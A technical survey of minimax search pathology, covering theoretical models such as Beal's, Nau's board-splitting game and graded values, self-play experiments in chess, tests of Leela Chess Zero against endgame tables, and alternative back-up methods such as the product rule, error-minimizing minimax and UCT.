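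On a board of four squares, the first player chooses a column and the second player chooses a square from it. If the only 1 is in the left column, the first player chooses the right column and wins. If there is a 1 in each column, the second player wins whichever column the first player chooses.

Nau makes each square a 1 with probability 38.2%. On a large board, the last player would almost always have a forced win if this probability were higher, and the opponent would if it were lower. His evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining part of the board, which is sensible because the last player is more likely to be winning when there are more of them.

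The rule becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. When one of its two moves wins and the other loses, a program that looks only one move ahead finds the winning move 58.8% of the time with fifteen moves left and 94.7% of the time with three left. A deeper search therefore relies on better estimates, but with fifteen moves left it chooses worse. The program is right 56.3% of the time at depth five, 53.8% at depth ten and 50.1% at depth thirteen. At depth fourteen it is right 100% of the time, because with one move left the winner can be determined with certainty from the number of 1s.

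Nau calculated these figures exactly, and simulations of 3,200 games for each length up to fourteen moves came within 4% of them. He stopped the calculations at fifteen moves because the computer crashed about 48 hours into the run for sixteen.

Shorter games of this kind don't show the effect. With seven moves left, correct choices rise from 76.5% at depth one to 80.6% at depth five. But the effect does appear in short games if each move divides the board into more pieces. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) simulated games with five moves left. Searching to depth three instead of depth one raised the share of correct choices from 84.2% to 89.1% when each move divided the board in two, but lowered it from 67.5% to 63.8% when each move divided the board into six.

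The same paper proves a more general theorem about large branching factors, which does not require positions to be simply won or lost, or errors to be fully independent. It does require the evaluation function to give its highest possible score to every kind of position with at least some minimum probability, whatever scores it gives to other positions at the same depth. If that minimum is above a threshold (38.2% for two moves per position, 16.5% for ten and 8.1% for thirty), deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the moves tie. A chess program with hundreds of possible scores would hardly ever give the highest one to a hopeless position, so the theorem has little relevance to chess. The board-splitting game does not meet the condition either, but deeper search still does harm there.

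### What the proofs assume

The table lists the assumptions about the game and the evaluation function in Beal's model, Nau's 1980 theorem and Nau's results for the board-splitting game.

| Assumption | Beal's model | Nau's theorem | Board-splitting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position is won or lost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every position has the same number of moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True values of sibling positions | Independent | Fixed by m and n | Independent |
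| Share of lost positions | Constant at every level | Fixed by m and n | Constant at every level |
| Errors at different positions are independent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the same depth |
| Errors are equally common at every depth | Yes | Yes | No, rarer near the end |
| Errors on won and lost positions are symmetrical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search stops before the game ends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three also assume a two-player game with alternating turns and no chance or hidden information. The program searches every line to the same depth, backs up the evaluations by minimax as though they were exact, and chooses at random between moves with equal values. A choice is correct if it leads to a forced win against a perfect opponent. This leaves out positions where every move loses, although some losing moves may be harder for a human opponent to punish. Beal's formula also requires errors to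 be rare, and Nau's theorem requires an infinite tree and an evaluation function with a finite number of possible scores.

Nau wrote that he excluded draws only to simplify the mathematics. Other assumptions matter more, such as the assumption that the search stops before the game ends. In chess, checkmate can come after few or many moves, and a search may find some of these endings early. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* states that most real games do not meet the assumption that all wins and losses lie at the same depth.

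The proofs show that looking further ahead does not necessarily improve minimax's decisions, but they do not show that it makes them worse in chess or checkers. Nau thought that most games have an underlying tendency towards pathology, which other factors usually override. He expected his theorem to extend to a much larger class of trees but had no proof for irregular ones. Beal concluded that his model lacked some essential property of real games. An obvious possible cause was the assumption that sibling positions are independent, because a single move in chess usually changes little on the board, and a player who is a queen ahead will often have many winning moves.

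## Models that explain why chess escapes the effect

Deeper search makes chess programs play better, so at least one assumption of the proofs must be false for chess. Researchers have tried to find out which by changing the assumptions one at a time and checking whether the harm disappears. Several quite different changes each remove it, so it is hard to say which of them explains chess.

### Neighbouring positions with similar values

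Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount that Beal, and Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, in separate papers in 1982, blamed the pathology on the assumption that sibling positions have independent values. In real games, siblings tend to have similar values.

Bratko and Gams assumed that parts of the game tree are uniform, meaning the same player wins from every position in them. Luštrek's doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007), gives their formulas. Suppose White wins everywhere in such a part, each position has two moves, and the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time. If White moves just above the leaves, minimax is wrong there only if the function is wrong about both moves, a 1% chance. One level further up, Black moves, and minimax is wrong if it was wrong about either move, a 2.0% chance. If Black moves just above the leaves instead, the error rate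 first rises to 19% and then falls to 3.6%. Two more levels reduce it to 0.08% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. In Beal's model, by contrast, a 10% error rate grows to 14.1% after two levels.

Bratko and Gams argued that the reliable values at the tops of these uniform parts could steady the rest of the search. Luštrek and Gams later generated random trees with uniform parts, but the pathology remained. Luštrek could not explain the mismatch and did not rule out a bug in the program that generated the trees, so the simulation is only weak evidence against the idea.

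A condition that Schrüfer, co-author of a competition chess program, published in 1986 shows how much similarity a game needs. Let P₁ be the share of won positions that have exactly one winning move. Small errors grow on the way up the tree if

b × P₁ > 1

and shrink if the product is less than 1. In Beal's model with two moves per position, the product is 1.53. In a game with thirty moves per position, errors shrink only if fewer than one won position in thirty depends on a single move.

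To test the effect of similarity, Nau kept the board, moves and evaluation function of the board-splitting game and changed only how he filled in the squares. He marked every move in the game tree +1 or −1 at random, then gave each final square a 1 if the marks on the path to it added up to a positive number and a 0 otherwise. Two squares reached by nearly the same sequence of moves share most of their marks, so they usually have the same value. The table shows Nau's results for how often a program picks the winning move when fourteen moves are left and only one of its two moves wins.

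| Search depth | Independent squares | Correlated squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

The figures for correlated squares come from simulations of 3,200 games for each length, and Nau found no pathology at any length tested. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, points out that counting 1s is much more accurate in the correlated game to begin with, as the first row of the table shows. Nau therefore changed two things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of similar neighbours from that of a better evaluation function. Kaindl also considers the improvement with depth too modest to explain how much chess programs gain from deeper search.

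Judea Pearl, who invented the board-splitting game, doubted that chess positions are as similar as Nau's correlated squares. He thought that a stupid move could spoil almost any chess position, and that neighbouring positions seem similar partly because people consider only the reasonable moves. Kaindl replied that a chess program looks at every move, including stupid ones, so in most of the positions it reaches, one side has already blundered too badly for a single bad move by the other to restore the balance. He conceded that this is hard to prove formally.

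### Games that end early

Pearl preferred another explanation, based on the early endings that the models leave out. When a chess program's search reaches checkmate, that position can be scored exactly. Deeper searches reach more of these endings, and the exact values may make up for the errors that minimax adds.

Pearl modelled this by scattering positions through the tree in which the player to move has already lost. As Luštrek reports, he calculated that the pathology disappears if the share of such positions is at least

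1 − (b + 1)^(1 − 1/b) / b.

This comes to about 13% with two moves per position and 8% with thirty. Luštrek and Gams confirmed in simulations that early endings remove the pathology, though it took more of them than Pearl had calculated.

In statistics from the chess program Merlin, Kaindl found that the game had ended in fewer than 0.1% of the positions searched in most cases, and seldom in as many as 1%. He added that searching deeper helps even when the program reaches no endings at all.

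But a position can have an exact value before the game is over. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which Bruce Abramson used this fact. In the board-splitting game, a complete row of 1s guarantees a win for the player who divides the board horizontally, because that player can always keep the half with the row in it. A complete column of 0s guarantees a win for the opponent. Abramson compared Nau's rule of counting 1s with a rule that also recognizes such rows, columns and diagonals and gives them an extreme score.

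Abramson generated 100 random games for each setting. One player looked only at the positions after its next move while the other searched deeper, and both used the same evaluation function. Deeper search did harm in some settings with the counting rule, but in none of those settings with the improved rule. The improved rule also helped in a setting without pathology, where a player searching ten levels into a twelve-level tree won 90 games instead of 66. With 100 games per setting, chance can easily shift a result by five wins or more, so the experiment could have missed a small loss. Abramson also counted wins, a less direct measure than Nau's share of correct moves.

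Abramson's improved rule recognizes fewer certain wins than Pearl's formula requires. He explained that Pearl had assumed exact values are equally common at every level, whereas the improved rule finds more of them deeper in the tree, where the boards are smaller and a complete row of 1s is more likely.

Kaindl thinks that something similar happens in chess, with captures in place of checkmates. A typical evaluation function mainly adds up the pieces on each side, so it will count a queen that the opponent is about to take. Searching a move further reveals the capture. Kaindl called a position quiescent to a given depth if searching to that depth leaves its score unchanged, and proposed a model in which evaluations of quiescent positions are more reliable. He couldn't analyse the model mathematically, and he conjectured that it matches chess. In most of the experiments he later published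 with Scheucher, in 1989, giving quiescent positions smaller errors removed the pathology.

### Evaluations that get more accurate

Another suggestion was that evaluation functions become more accurate as a game goes on, so a deeper search starts from better estimates. To offset the growth of errors in Beal's model, the error rate at the leaves would have to fall by more than a third every two levels with two moves per position, and by seven-eighths with forty. Pearl's own estimate of the required fall with two moves, as Luštrek reports it, was a little over half.

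The board-splitting game is pathological despite a large improvement of this kind, and chess evaluation functions may not improve at all. Experts Nau consulted doubted that they do, and Kaindl saw no sign of improvement in the functions that chess programs use.

In 1998, Scheucher and Kaindl gave a different reason why errors might fall with depth. They suggested that a function is less likely to be wrong about who is winning when its score is extreme. In their model, extreme scores were more common deeper in the tree, so the error rate fell with depth although the function itself was no better there. When they also gave neighbouring positions similar values, the pathology disappeared. Similar values alone were mostly enough to remove it. They did not report the effect of falling errors alone, because they thought Pearl's calculation had already covered that case. Luštrek thinks they were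 probably wrong.

### Values on a scale

In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) tested the case that Scheucher and Kaindl had left out. They kept Beal's model, including its independent sibling values, but made the values of positions continuous. The evaluation function's estimate differs from the true value by a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation at every depth. In this model, deeper search improves decisions.

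To compare it with Beal's model, they converted the values back into wins and losses by counting every position above a threshold as won. The function then gets the winner wrong only if its error moves the estimate across the threshold. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, this happens 31% of the time for a position 5 points from the threshold, but only 0.1% of the time for a position 30 points away. In Beal's model, the function confuses wins and losses at the same rate however one-sided the position is.

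Close calls are more common near the root. Each maximum discards low values and each minimum discards high ones, so the values crowd together toward the root. For example, suppose the values at the bottom of a tree are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each position has two moves, and the line is at 61.8, which keeps the share of wins the same at every second level. The share of positions within 10 points of the line is as follows:

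| Levels above the bottom | Positions within 10 points of the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 8 | 82% |

A shallow search applies its evaluation function near the top of the tree, where most positions are nearly even. A deeper search applies it further down, where one side is often clearly ahead, so it makes fewer mistakes about who is winning. Lustrek and colleagues concluded that this is enough to remove the pathology.

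It doesn't fully explain why deeper search helps, though, because the two effects roughly cancel when errors are very small. With two moves per position, the evaluation function makes 1.53 times fewer mistakes about the winner when applied two levels further down, but minimax multiplies those mistakes by 1.53 on the way back up. Luštrek attributes the net gain to the way the estimates of sibling positions interact.

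Suppose a program must choose between two moves whose true values are 10 and 9, so the position is worth 10. The program's estimate of each move is independently 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability, and it takes the higher estimate as the value of the position. If it estimates the better move at 12, the maximum is 12 whatever the other estimate is. If it estimates the better move at 8, the maximum is 8 when the other estimate is 7, and 11 when the other estimate is 11. The weaker move therefore never increases an overestimate of the better move, and it turns half of the underestimates of 2 points into overestimates of 1. The average size of the error falls from 2 points to 1.75.

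With normally distributed errors, the weaker move can also make an overestimate worse, but it corrects underestimates more often. It changes the result only if its estimate exceeds the better move's, which is more likely when the better move's estimate is too low than when it is too high. Where the opponent moves, the effect is reversed, and the higher-valued sibling tends to correct overestimates.

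The benefit depends on how far apart the siblings' true values are. If they differ by one standard deviation of the error, taking the maximum reduces the average squared error by 20%. If they are equal, there is no reduction, and if they are far apart, the weaker move rarely matters. In his mathematical analysis, Luštrek assumed the same gap between siblings at every level, and he acknowledged that the explanation was less general than one might wish.

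### Coarse scores and many moves

The crowding of values also explains when the pathology returns. In the example, 82% of positions eight levels up have values within a 20-point band. Scores in one-point steps leave about twenty different values to distinguish these positions, but 20-point steps leave only one or two, which effectively turns the game into Beal's, with only wins and losses. Luštrek found that the pathology returns when a model has few enough distinct values.

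A high branching factor speeds up this crowding, because each level of minimax keeps one value and discards the other b − 1. Every two levels, values near the line become 1.53 times as crowded with two moves per position and almost eight times as crowded with forty. A game with many moves per position therefore needs a finer scale.

Similarity between neighbouring positions slows the crowding, since discarding a value matters less if the one that remains is close to it. In an earlier model, Luštrek gave each position a value near that of its parent, so a move typically changed the value by one unit. Deeper search reduced errors as long as the scale of values extended at least four units in each direction from the starting position. When it extended less than three, the pathology returned, because positions near the end of the scale had no room to vary. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007),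 in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, varied the branching factor, the number of values and the similarity together, since earlier studies had concentrated on one at a time.

Using a large number of values does not by itself remove the pathology. Bratko and Gams replaced wins and losses with many equally likely values and still found it, but they attached no particular meaning to the values. In the model with a continuous scale, the size of the errors also matters. Small errors are common and large ones rare, so the evaluation function seldom mistakes a very good position for a very bad one.

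### Choosing between the explanations

Similar neighbours, early endings and graded values can each remove the pathology alone, at least in some models. More accurate evaluations could too, but only if they improved faster than they do in the board-splitting game. For chess, early endings look like the weakest explanation, because checkmates and other endings are usually at least eighty times rarer than Pearl's formula requires for a game with thirty moves per position.

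The explanations overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. Abramson thought Nau's and Pearl's explanations did not necessarily contradict each other, and Luštrek treats an early ending as an extreme case of similarity because it acts like the root of a uniform subtree. In the model with a continuous scale, evaluations again improve, but because the positions are clearer rather than because the function is better. Chess could easily have all of these features.

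The main disagreement is over whether avoiding pathology requires sibling positions to be related or errors to be graded. In their early work, Beal, Nau, and Bratko and Gams all thought that the flaw in the models was the assumption that siblings are independent. The 2005 model shows that siblings can be independent without pathology, provided that errors are graded. It needs fewer assumptions than the alternatives, but that is not evidence that it explains chess, where neighbouring positions clearly are related.

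It is also unclear what a graded value means in chess. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and nothing in the rules makes one won position worth 62 and another 70. In their work on chess endgames, Sadikov and his colleagues graded positions by the number of moves to checkmate. They argued that a player who knew only which positions were won could wander among them forever and deliver checkmate only by accident. This is a good reason to grade won positions, but it does not show that a program's errors on such a scale are normally distributed or independent from one position to the next. Kaindl argued that they are not independent, because the errors, like the values, depend on relationships between pieces that change only gradually. If two sibling positions have the same error, it cancels out when the program compares them, and a model that assumes independent errors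 leaves this out.

Luštrek tested one assumption of his model using the chess program Crafty. For 450,000 positions from a game, he compared the program's score for each position with its scores for the positions one move later. The differences were mostly small and roughly normally distributed, as in his model. This comparison did not measure the errors in the scores, because that would require the true values, which nobody knows for most chess positions.

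Pearl argued that minimax does amplify errors in ordinary games, and that other processes merely hide the damage. Even a model that matched chess in every respect researchers can measure would not refute this argument. If he was right, chess programs improve with depth despite the way they back up their estimates, and a better way of combining the same estimates would make them stronger still.

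## Measurements of search depth in real board games

The simplest way to measure how search depth affects playing strength is to have a program play against itself. Both sides use the same evaluation function, but one searches deeper, usually by one ply (one move by one player). Ken Thompson began these experiments in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion.

### Self-play between copies of one program

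Researchers usually express the result in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) recounts that Belle gained an average of 246 points per ply at depths of three to eight plies. Later experiments with other programs, at depths of up to nine plies, mostly found gains of about 200 to 230 points.

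In chess, the gain from each extra ply hardly seemed to shrink as search depth increased. This was surprising because, in Othello and checkers, each extra ply helped less than the one before. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to nine plies make enough errors to hide the effect.

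Heinz thought the matches had been too short to settle the question. Thompson's had 20 games each. A score of 75% over 20 games has a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 Elo points. That is enough to show that the deeper program is stronger, but not whether the ninth ply adds less than the fifth.

Heinz therefore ran matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. The last column of the table leaves out draws.

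| Depths in plies | Deeper side wins | Draws | Deeper side loses | Elo gain | Deeper side's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 80% |
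| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 79% |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 75% |

The gain halves between seven and twelve plies, and Heinz found with 95% confidence that returns diminished over the whole range. Much of the decline comes from more frequent draws. At ten plies against nine, the deeper side won 80% of the decisive games, almost the same as at six against five, but nearly half the games were now drawn. When both sides play well, the better player has fewer mistakes to exploit. The falling Elo gain may therefore understate how much the extra ply still improves the choice of move.

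Deeper search did not come close to weakening play in any of these matches. The depths are nominal because Fritz, like most chess programs, searched some lines further than others. The results therefore apply to a complete program with its usual refinements, not to the plain minimax search analyzed in the proofs.

In 1985, Monty Newborn proposed measuring how often a program changes its preferred move when it searches one ply deeper. In a 1997 test on 347 positions, the program Crafty still changed its move about 15% to 17% of the time at depths of nine to fourteen plies. Guid and Bratko later ran similar tests with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search depended on the value of the position and the quality of the evaluation function.

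Newborn assumed that when a deeper search changed the chosen move, the new move would usually be better. But a change may also replace the right move with a wrong one, or one good move with another, and counting changes doesn't distinguish these cases. Match scores from self-play don't either, because they average over everything that happens in the games.

### Random numbers in place of evaluations

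Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluation function with random numbers. The program played at random when it searched one ply ahead, but its play quickly got stronger as it searched deeper. According to Isenberg in the chess-programming forum discussion *random evaluation perturbation factor*, the opponent in these tests chose its moves at random and lost badly to the searching program. Beal and Smith took steps to keep the searching program from benefiting unfairly from detecting checkmate in advance.

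The explanation is mobility, the number of moves a player has available. Suppose that a program searching two plies can play move A, which leaves the opponent 10 replies, or move B, which leaves 30. It gives each of the 40 resulting positions a random score and rates each move by the lowest score that follows it, which represents the opponent's best reply. The lowest of all 40 scores is equally likely to be at any position, so three times out of four it follows move B, and the program plays A. The search therefore tends to restrict the opponent's choices. A three-ply search also takes the highest score among the program's own next moves, so it tends to lead to positions where the program has many moves.

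In chess, a player with more moves available is often better off, because strong pieces have many moves and a player in check has few. In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, Levene and Fenner mathematically study minimax search when the leaf values are random. They had earlier proved that searching two plies beats searching one if a move is better the more it restricts the opponent, and conjectured that the result extends to greater depths.

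This effect could not occur in Beal's and Nau's models, because every position in them had the same number of moves. With random scores in such a tree, the program would choose at random however deep it searched. In chess, the shape of the tree carries information that minimax can exploit even when the evaluation function is useless. This is another reason the proofs might not apply to chess, besides similar neighbours and graded values.

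But the experiment is a weak test for pathology, because the decisions of a program that starts by playing at random can't get much worse. Deeper search could still harm the decisions of a program with a good evaluation function.

### Worse estimates and better moves

To tell whether a particular decision got worse, researchers need to know the right move. Endgame tables provide it for chess positions with few pieces. A computer works backwards from every possible checkmate and stores the exact result of every position, and usually the number of moves needed to reach that result.

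In 2005, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the chess ending of king and rook against king. According to *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018), they found that deeper search could make the program's estimates less accurate while improving its choice of moves. The suggested reason is bias, which means that the estimates at the edge of the search are all off by about the same amount, so the positions stay in the right order.

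For example, suppose one move leads to mate in 10 and another to mate in 12. A shallow search estimates them at 12 and 11. These errors are small, but the program picks the slower mate. A deeper search estimates them at 6 and 8. Both estimates are off by 4, but the program picks the faster mate.

A drop in the accuracy of backed-up values in a real game is therefore not evidence of search pathology. Beal's model is still pathological, because the choice of move gets worse too.

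### A neural program checked against exact results

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used endgame tables to test Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network. The network gives each move a probability, called the policy, and estimates the value of the position. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest probability. With search, it runs a chosen number of simulations, each of which extends the tree and updates the average value of the moves leading to the new position. The researchers measured search by the number of simulations instead of depth.

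The test covered 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, excluding those where every move has the same result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Summing the reported figures for nine endgames gives 47,586 mistakes for a strong network without search and 714 with 400 simulations. For a weak network, from early in training, search reduced the total from about 2.06 million to 172,000. Search removed more than 90% of the mistakes in both cases, but the weak network with search still made more than three times as many as the strong network without it.

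In some positions, however, search replaced a right move with a wrong one. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%, so the program plays correctly without search. But the network's value estimate is higher after the king move, and with up to 1,600 simulations the program plays the king move. At about 2,200 simulations the search tree is deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onwards the program plays the pawn move again.

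Comparing only zero and 1,600 simulations would show that search did harm here, while comparing zero and 2,700 would show no effect. The harm occurred because the search replaced a good judgement from the program's policy output with a bad one from its value output. In the cases that Haque and colleagues describe, a large enough search corrected the error, although a position that the policy had also misjudged needed about 12,000 simulations.

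Search may look more reliable in these endings than it is in a full game, because checkmate is often close enough for the search to reach. In the ending of queen against rook, search corrected all the network's mistakes when mate was near, and the mistakes that remained were in positions where mate was far away. The strong network also dates from 2021, so its error counts are a poor guide to how often current programs go wrong.

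### Games where looking ahead does harm

The 2010 study by Nau and colleagues looked for pathology directly in two chess endgames, kalah and the 8-puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues give its measure. For a search of depth d,

degree of pathology = share of correct decisions at depth d / share of correct decisions at depth d + 1.

If a program is right 80% of the time at depth three and 76% at depth four, the degree of pathology is 80/76, or about 1.05. A value above 1 means that looking further ahead made decisions worse.

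In the chess endgames, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, although deeper search was better for each endgame as a whole. In the 8-puzzle, which has no opponent, 19.7% of positions were pathological. In Kalah, a player picks up all the seeds in one pit and drops them one by one into the pits that follow. When the game's branching factor was high enough, deeper search led to worse decisions throughout the game.

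Zuckerman and colleagues call kalah the first real game to show search pathology consistently. But Nau and his co-authors had modified the rules to make the experiments easier, so it is safer to say that a variant of a real game is pathological. Even so, the result shows that pathology is not limited to artificial trees built for a proof.

The study used simulated trees to find out which features matter most. Pathology was more common and more severe in trees with a high branching factor. It was also worse when the evaluation function had low granularity (few possible scores) and when local similarity was low (the values of nearby positions were only weakly related). The theoretical models had suggested these same features. The study also treated two other explanations as special cases of local similarity. One was that some positions can be evaluated much more reliably than others. The other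 came from earlier work in which Nau removed the pathology from a game by letting players reach the same position by more than one route.

Kalah at high branching factors fits these trends well. But real games differ in many ways at once, and a researcher can't make neighbouring chess positions more similar without changing other properties of the game. The evidence that each factor causes pathology by itself therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

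### How far chess escapes

Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game that both players can win must contain "local pathologies", places in the tree where a deeper search is less reliable. Any such game has some positions where every move loses. As in Beal's model, these positions cause the pathology, because misjudging any one move is enough to make the position look won.

The error doesn't hurt the player in such a position, since no move would save the game. It does harm one move earlier, when the other player may reject the winning move that leads there. The argument also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, which is doubtful in chess. It gives a good reason to expect some local pathology but doesn't indicate how much.

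Chess is therefore not pathological on average, although many individual positions are. Self-play supports the average result for whole games at depths of three to twelve plies, using evaluation functions that programmers use in practice, and the 2010 study supports it for two endgames. Both results depend on the evaluation function as well as the game, so a different function could change them. For example, Abramson removed the harm from some versions of the board-splitting game by improving the evaluation function without changing the rules.

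A chess program would benefit from stopping early only in the pathological positions, and it would have to recognize them without knowing the right move. In kalah with a high branching factor, however, a program that uses ordinary minimax would do better to search less deeply from the start.

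## Whether other game-search methods remove the effect

In the board-splitting game and in modified kalah, the programs that chose worse when they searched deeper all used minimax. If minimax causes the problem, a program that searches the same positions but combines its estimates differently should not get worse with depth.

### Multiplying probabilities

Minimax treats leaf estimates as exact. Judea Pearl proposed treating each estimate as the probability that the program can force a win from that leaf, and Nau tested the idea in 1983. Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

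| | Win probability after first reply | Win probability after second reply | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Move B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Minimax rates each move by the opponent's best reply and plays A. A move wins only if the program can still win after every reply, so the product rule multiplies the probabilities of winning after each reply and plays B. After A, the opponent has two good chances of finding a winning reply, and minimax counts only one.

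On the program's turn, it needs only one winning move, so the rule multiplies together the chances that each move fails and subtracts the product from 1. The starting position here has a value of 1 − 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.52.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if they are independent. If the two positions after A are so alike that they are either both won or both lost, A wins half the time. B wins at most 40% of the time, so A, the minimax choice, would have been correct.

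Nau tried the rule on the board-splitting game, using the share of favourable squares as the probability of a win. The table shows how often each method picks the winning move in positions with ten moves left, where each move splits the board in two and only one of the two available moves wins.

| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 68.3% |
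| 7 | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 74.7% |

In simulations of 3,200 games, Nau found no pathology with the product rule at any length up to thirteen moves. On boards with correlated squares, where minimax is not pathological, the two methods differed by at most about 1.3%, which could be chance.

Choosing better moves brought few extra wins. Nau had the two methods play each other 3,200 times at each search depth, with both searching equally far. At the depths where their play could differ, the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of the games. A more careful conversion of square counts into probabilities raised its best result only to 54.9%. Nau's explanation is that the methods differ much at only a few of the decisions in a game. In a ten-move game with searches of depth six, both methods play perfectly once seven moves are left, so only the first three moves can give either one an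 advantage. From each method's accuracy on those three moves, Nau calculated that the product rule should win 53.9% of the games, and it won 54.0%.

One drawback of the product rule is that it can't use alpha-beta pruning, because every leaf changes the product. Chess programs rely on this shortcut to skip branches that cannot affect minimax's choice. If move A is worth 3 and the first reply to B leads to a position worth 2, minimax can reject B without looking at the other replies. In the best case, pruning lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

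### Keeping the shallower estimate

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, found that the product rule becomes pathological in the board-splitting game with an artificial evaluation function that misjudges the winner at a fixed rate, like the one in Beal's model. They cite a 1983 theorem by Tzeng and Purdom that the product rule is not pathological in this game, but the theorem covers only the evaluation function that counts squares.

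A calculation with Beal's model shows why multiplying may not remove the effect. In this example, each position has two moves, the error rate is 10%, and the program converts each judgement into the correct probability of a win before multiplying. If it evaluates the positions one level below its two moves, it picks the losing move 11.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for minimax and 10% for direct evaluation of the two moves. Multiplying uses the deeper estimates better than minimax does, but the program still discards the more reliable shallow ones.

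Error-minimizing minimax, the method that Wilson and colleagues proposed, makes two judgements of who is winning at each position in the tree, one by evaluating the position directly and one by backing up values from below. It calculates how likely each judgement is to be wrong and keeps the more reliable one.

In their example, the program looks two moves ahead with an evaluation function that is wrong 10% of the time. After move A, both replies seem to lead to a win for the program. The backed-up judgement that A wins is wrong if either leaf is wrong, a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Direct evaluation also says that A wins and is wrong only 10% of the time, so the program uses the 10%. After move B, one reply seems to win for the opponent and the other doesn't. The judgement that B loses is wrong only if the program has misjudged the first reply and not the second, a probability of 0.1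 × 0.9 = 9%, so here the program uses the deeper search. The starting position looks won because of A. That is wrong if A really loses and B does too:

0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%.

Without the direct evaluations, it would be 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3%.

Wilson and colleagues compared the three methods on 10,000 boards with ten moves each, at search depths of one, three and five. With the artificial function and independent squares, error-minimizing minimax was the only method whose choices did not get worse with depth. With the function that counts squares, error-minimizing minimax was clearly better than minimax but slightly worse than the product rule.

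The method requires knowing how often the program's evaluation function is wrong. Wilson and colleagues measured this for square counts by solving many games completely, which nobody can do for chess. The method also assumes that errors are independent, and it cannot use alpha-beta pruning. Evaluating every position instead of only the leaves adds about 3% to the number of evaluations in a game with thirty moves per position, but doubles it in a game with two.

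In a 2018 study, Zuckerman and colleagues tested the same method further. On 5,000 boards with eleven moves each and an artificial function that was wrong 20% of the time, the method made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at depth seven. Its accuracy dipped slightly between depths seven and nine. The researchers attributed the dip to the method misjudging which positions were really won, and it disappeared when they supplied that information.

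The experiments also used boards between the two extremes, made by starting with correlated squares and refilling a share of them at random. At depth five with the artificial function, error-minimizing minimax did better on every mixture, with 26% more correct choices when all the squares were independent. With the function that counts squares, it did better only when about half or more of the squares were refilled. This is less encouraging for games like chess, where neighbouring positions are similar.

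In kalah, with the same modified rules as in the 2010 study, the method won more games than minimax at every depth tested, over 10,000 random games per depth. Zuckerman and colleagues assumed an error rate of 20%, which they chose by trial and error. Both sides searched to the same depth, so minimax got no benefit from the time pruning would have saved. The results also don't show whether the method's own choices improve as it searches deeper, so whether it removes the pathology in kalah is still unknown.

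### Averaging over samples

A program can search some lines more deeply than others. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that it is often better to search further along the moves that are likely to be played, or where the values are uncertain. Monte Carlo tree search does this by sampling. The Go program AlphaGo made it famous, and Leela Chess Zero uses a version of it.

In each iteration, as in Leela's simulations, the program follows one line of moves through its tree, adds and evaluates a new position at the end, and updates the average values along the line. In the standard version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), it chooses the line by taking, at each position, the move with the highest

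average value + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this matters. Suppose that after 100 visits one move averages 0.60 over 80 visits and another averages 0.50 over 20. With c = 0.2, the scores are 0.65 and 0.60, and the program tries the first move again. With c = 1, they are 0.84 and 0.98, and it tries the second. Where the opponent is to move, the program does the same calculation from the opponent's side.

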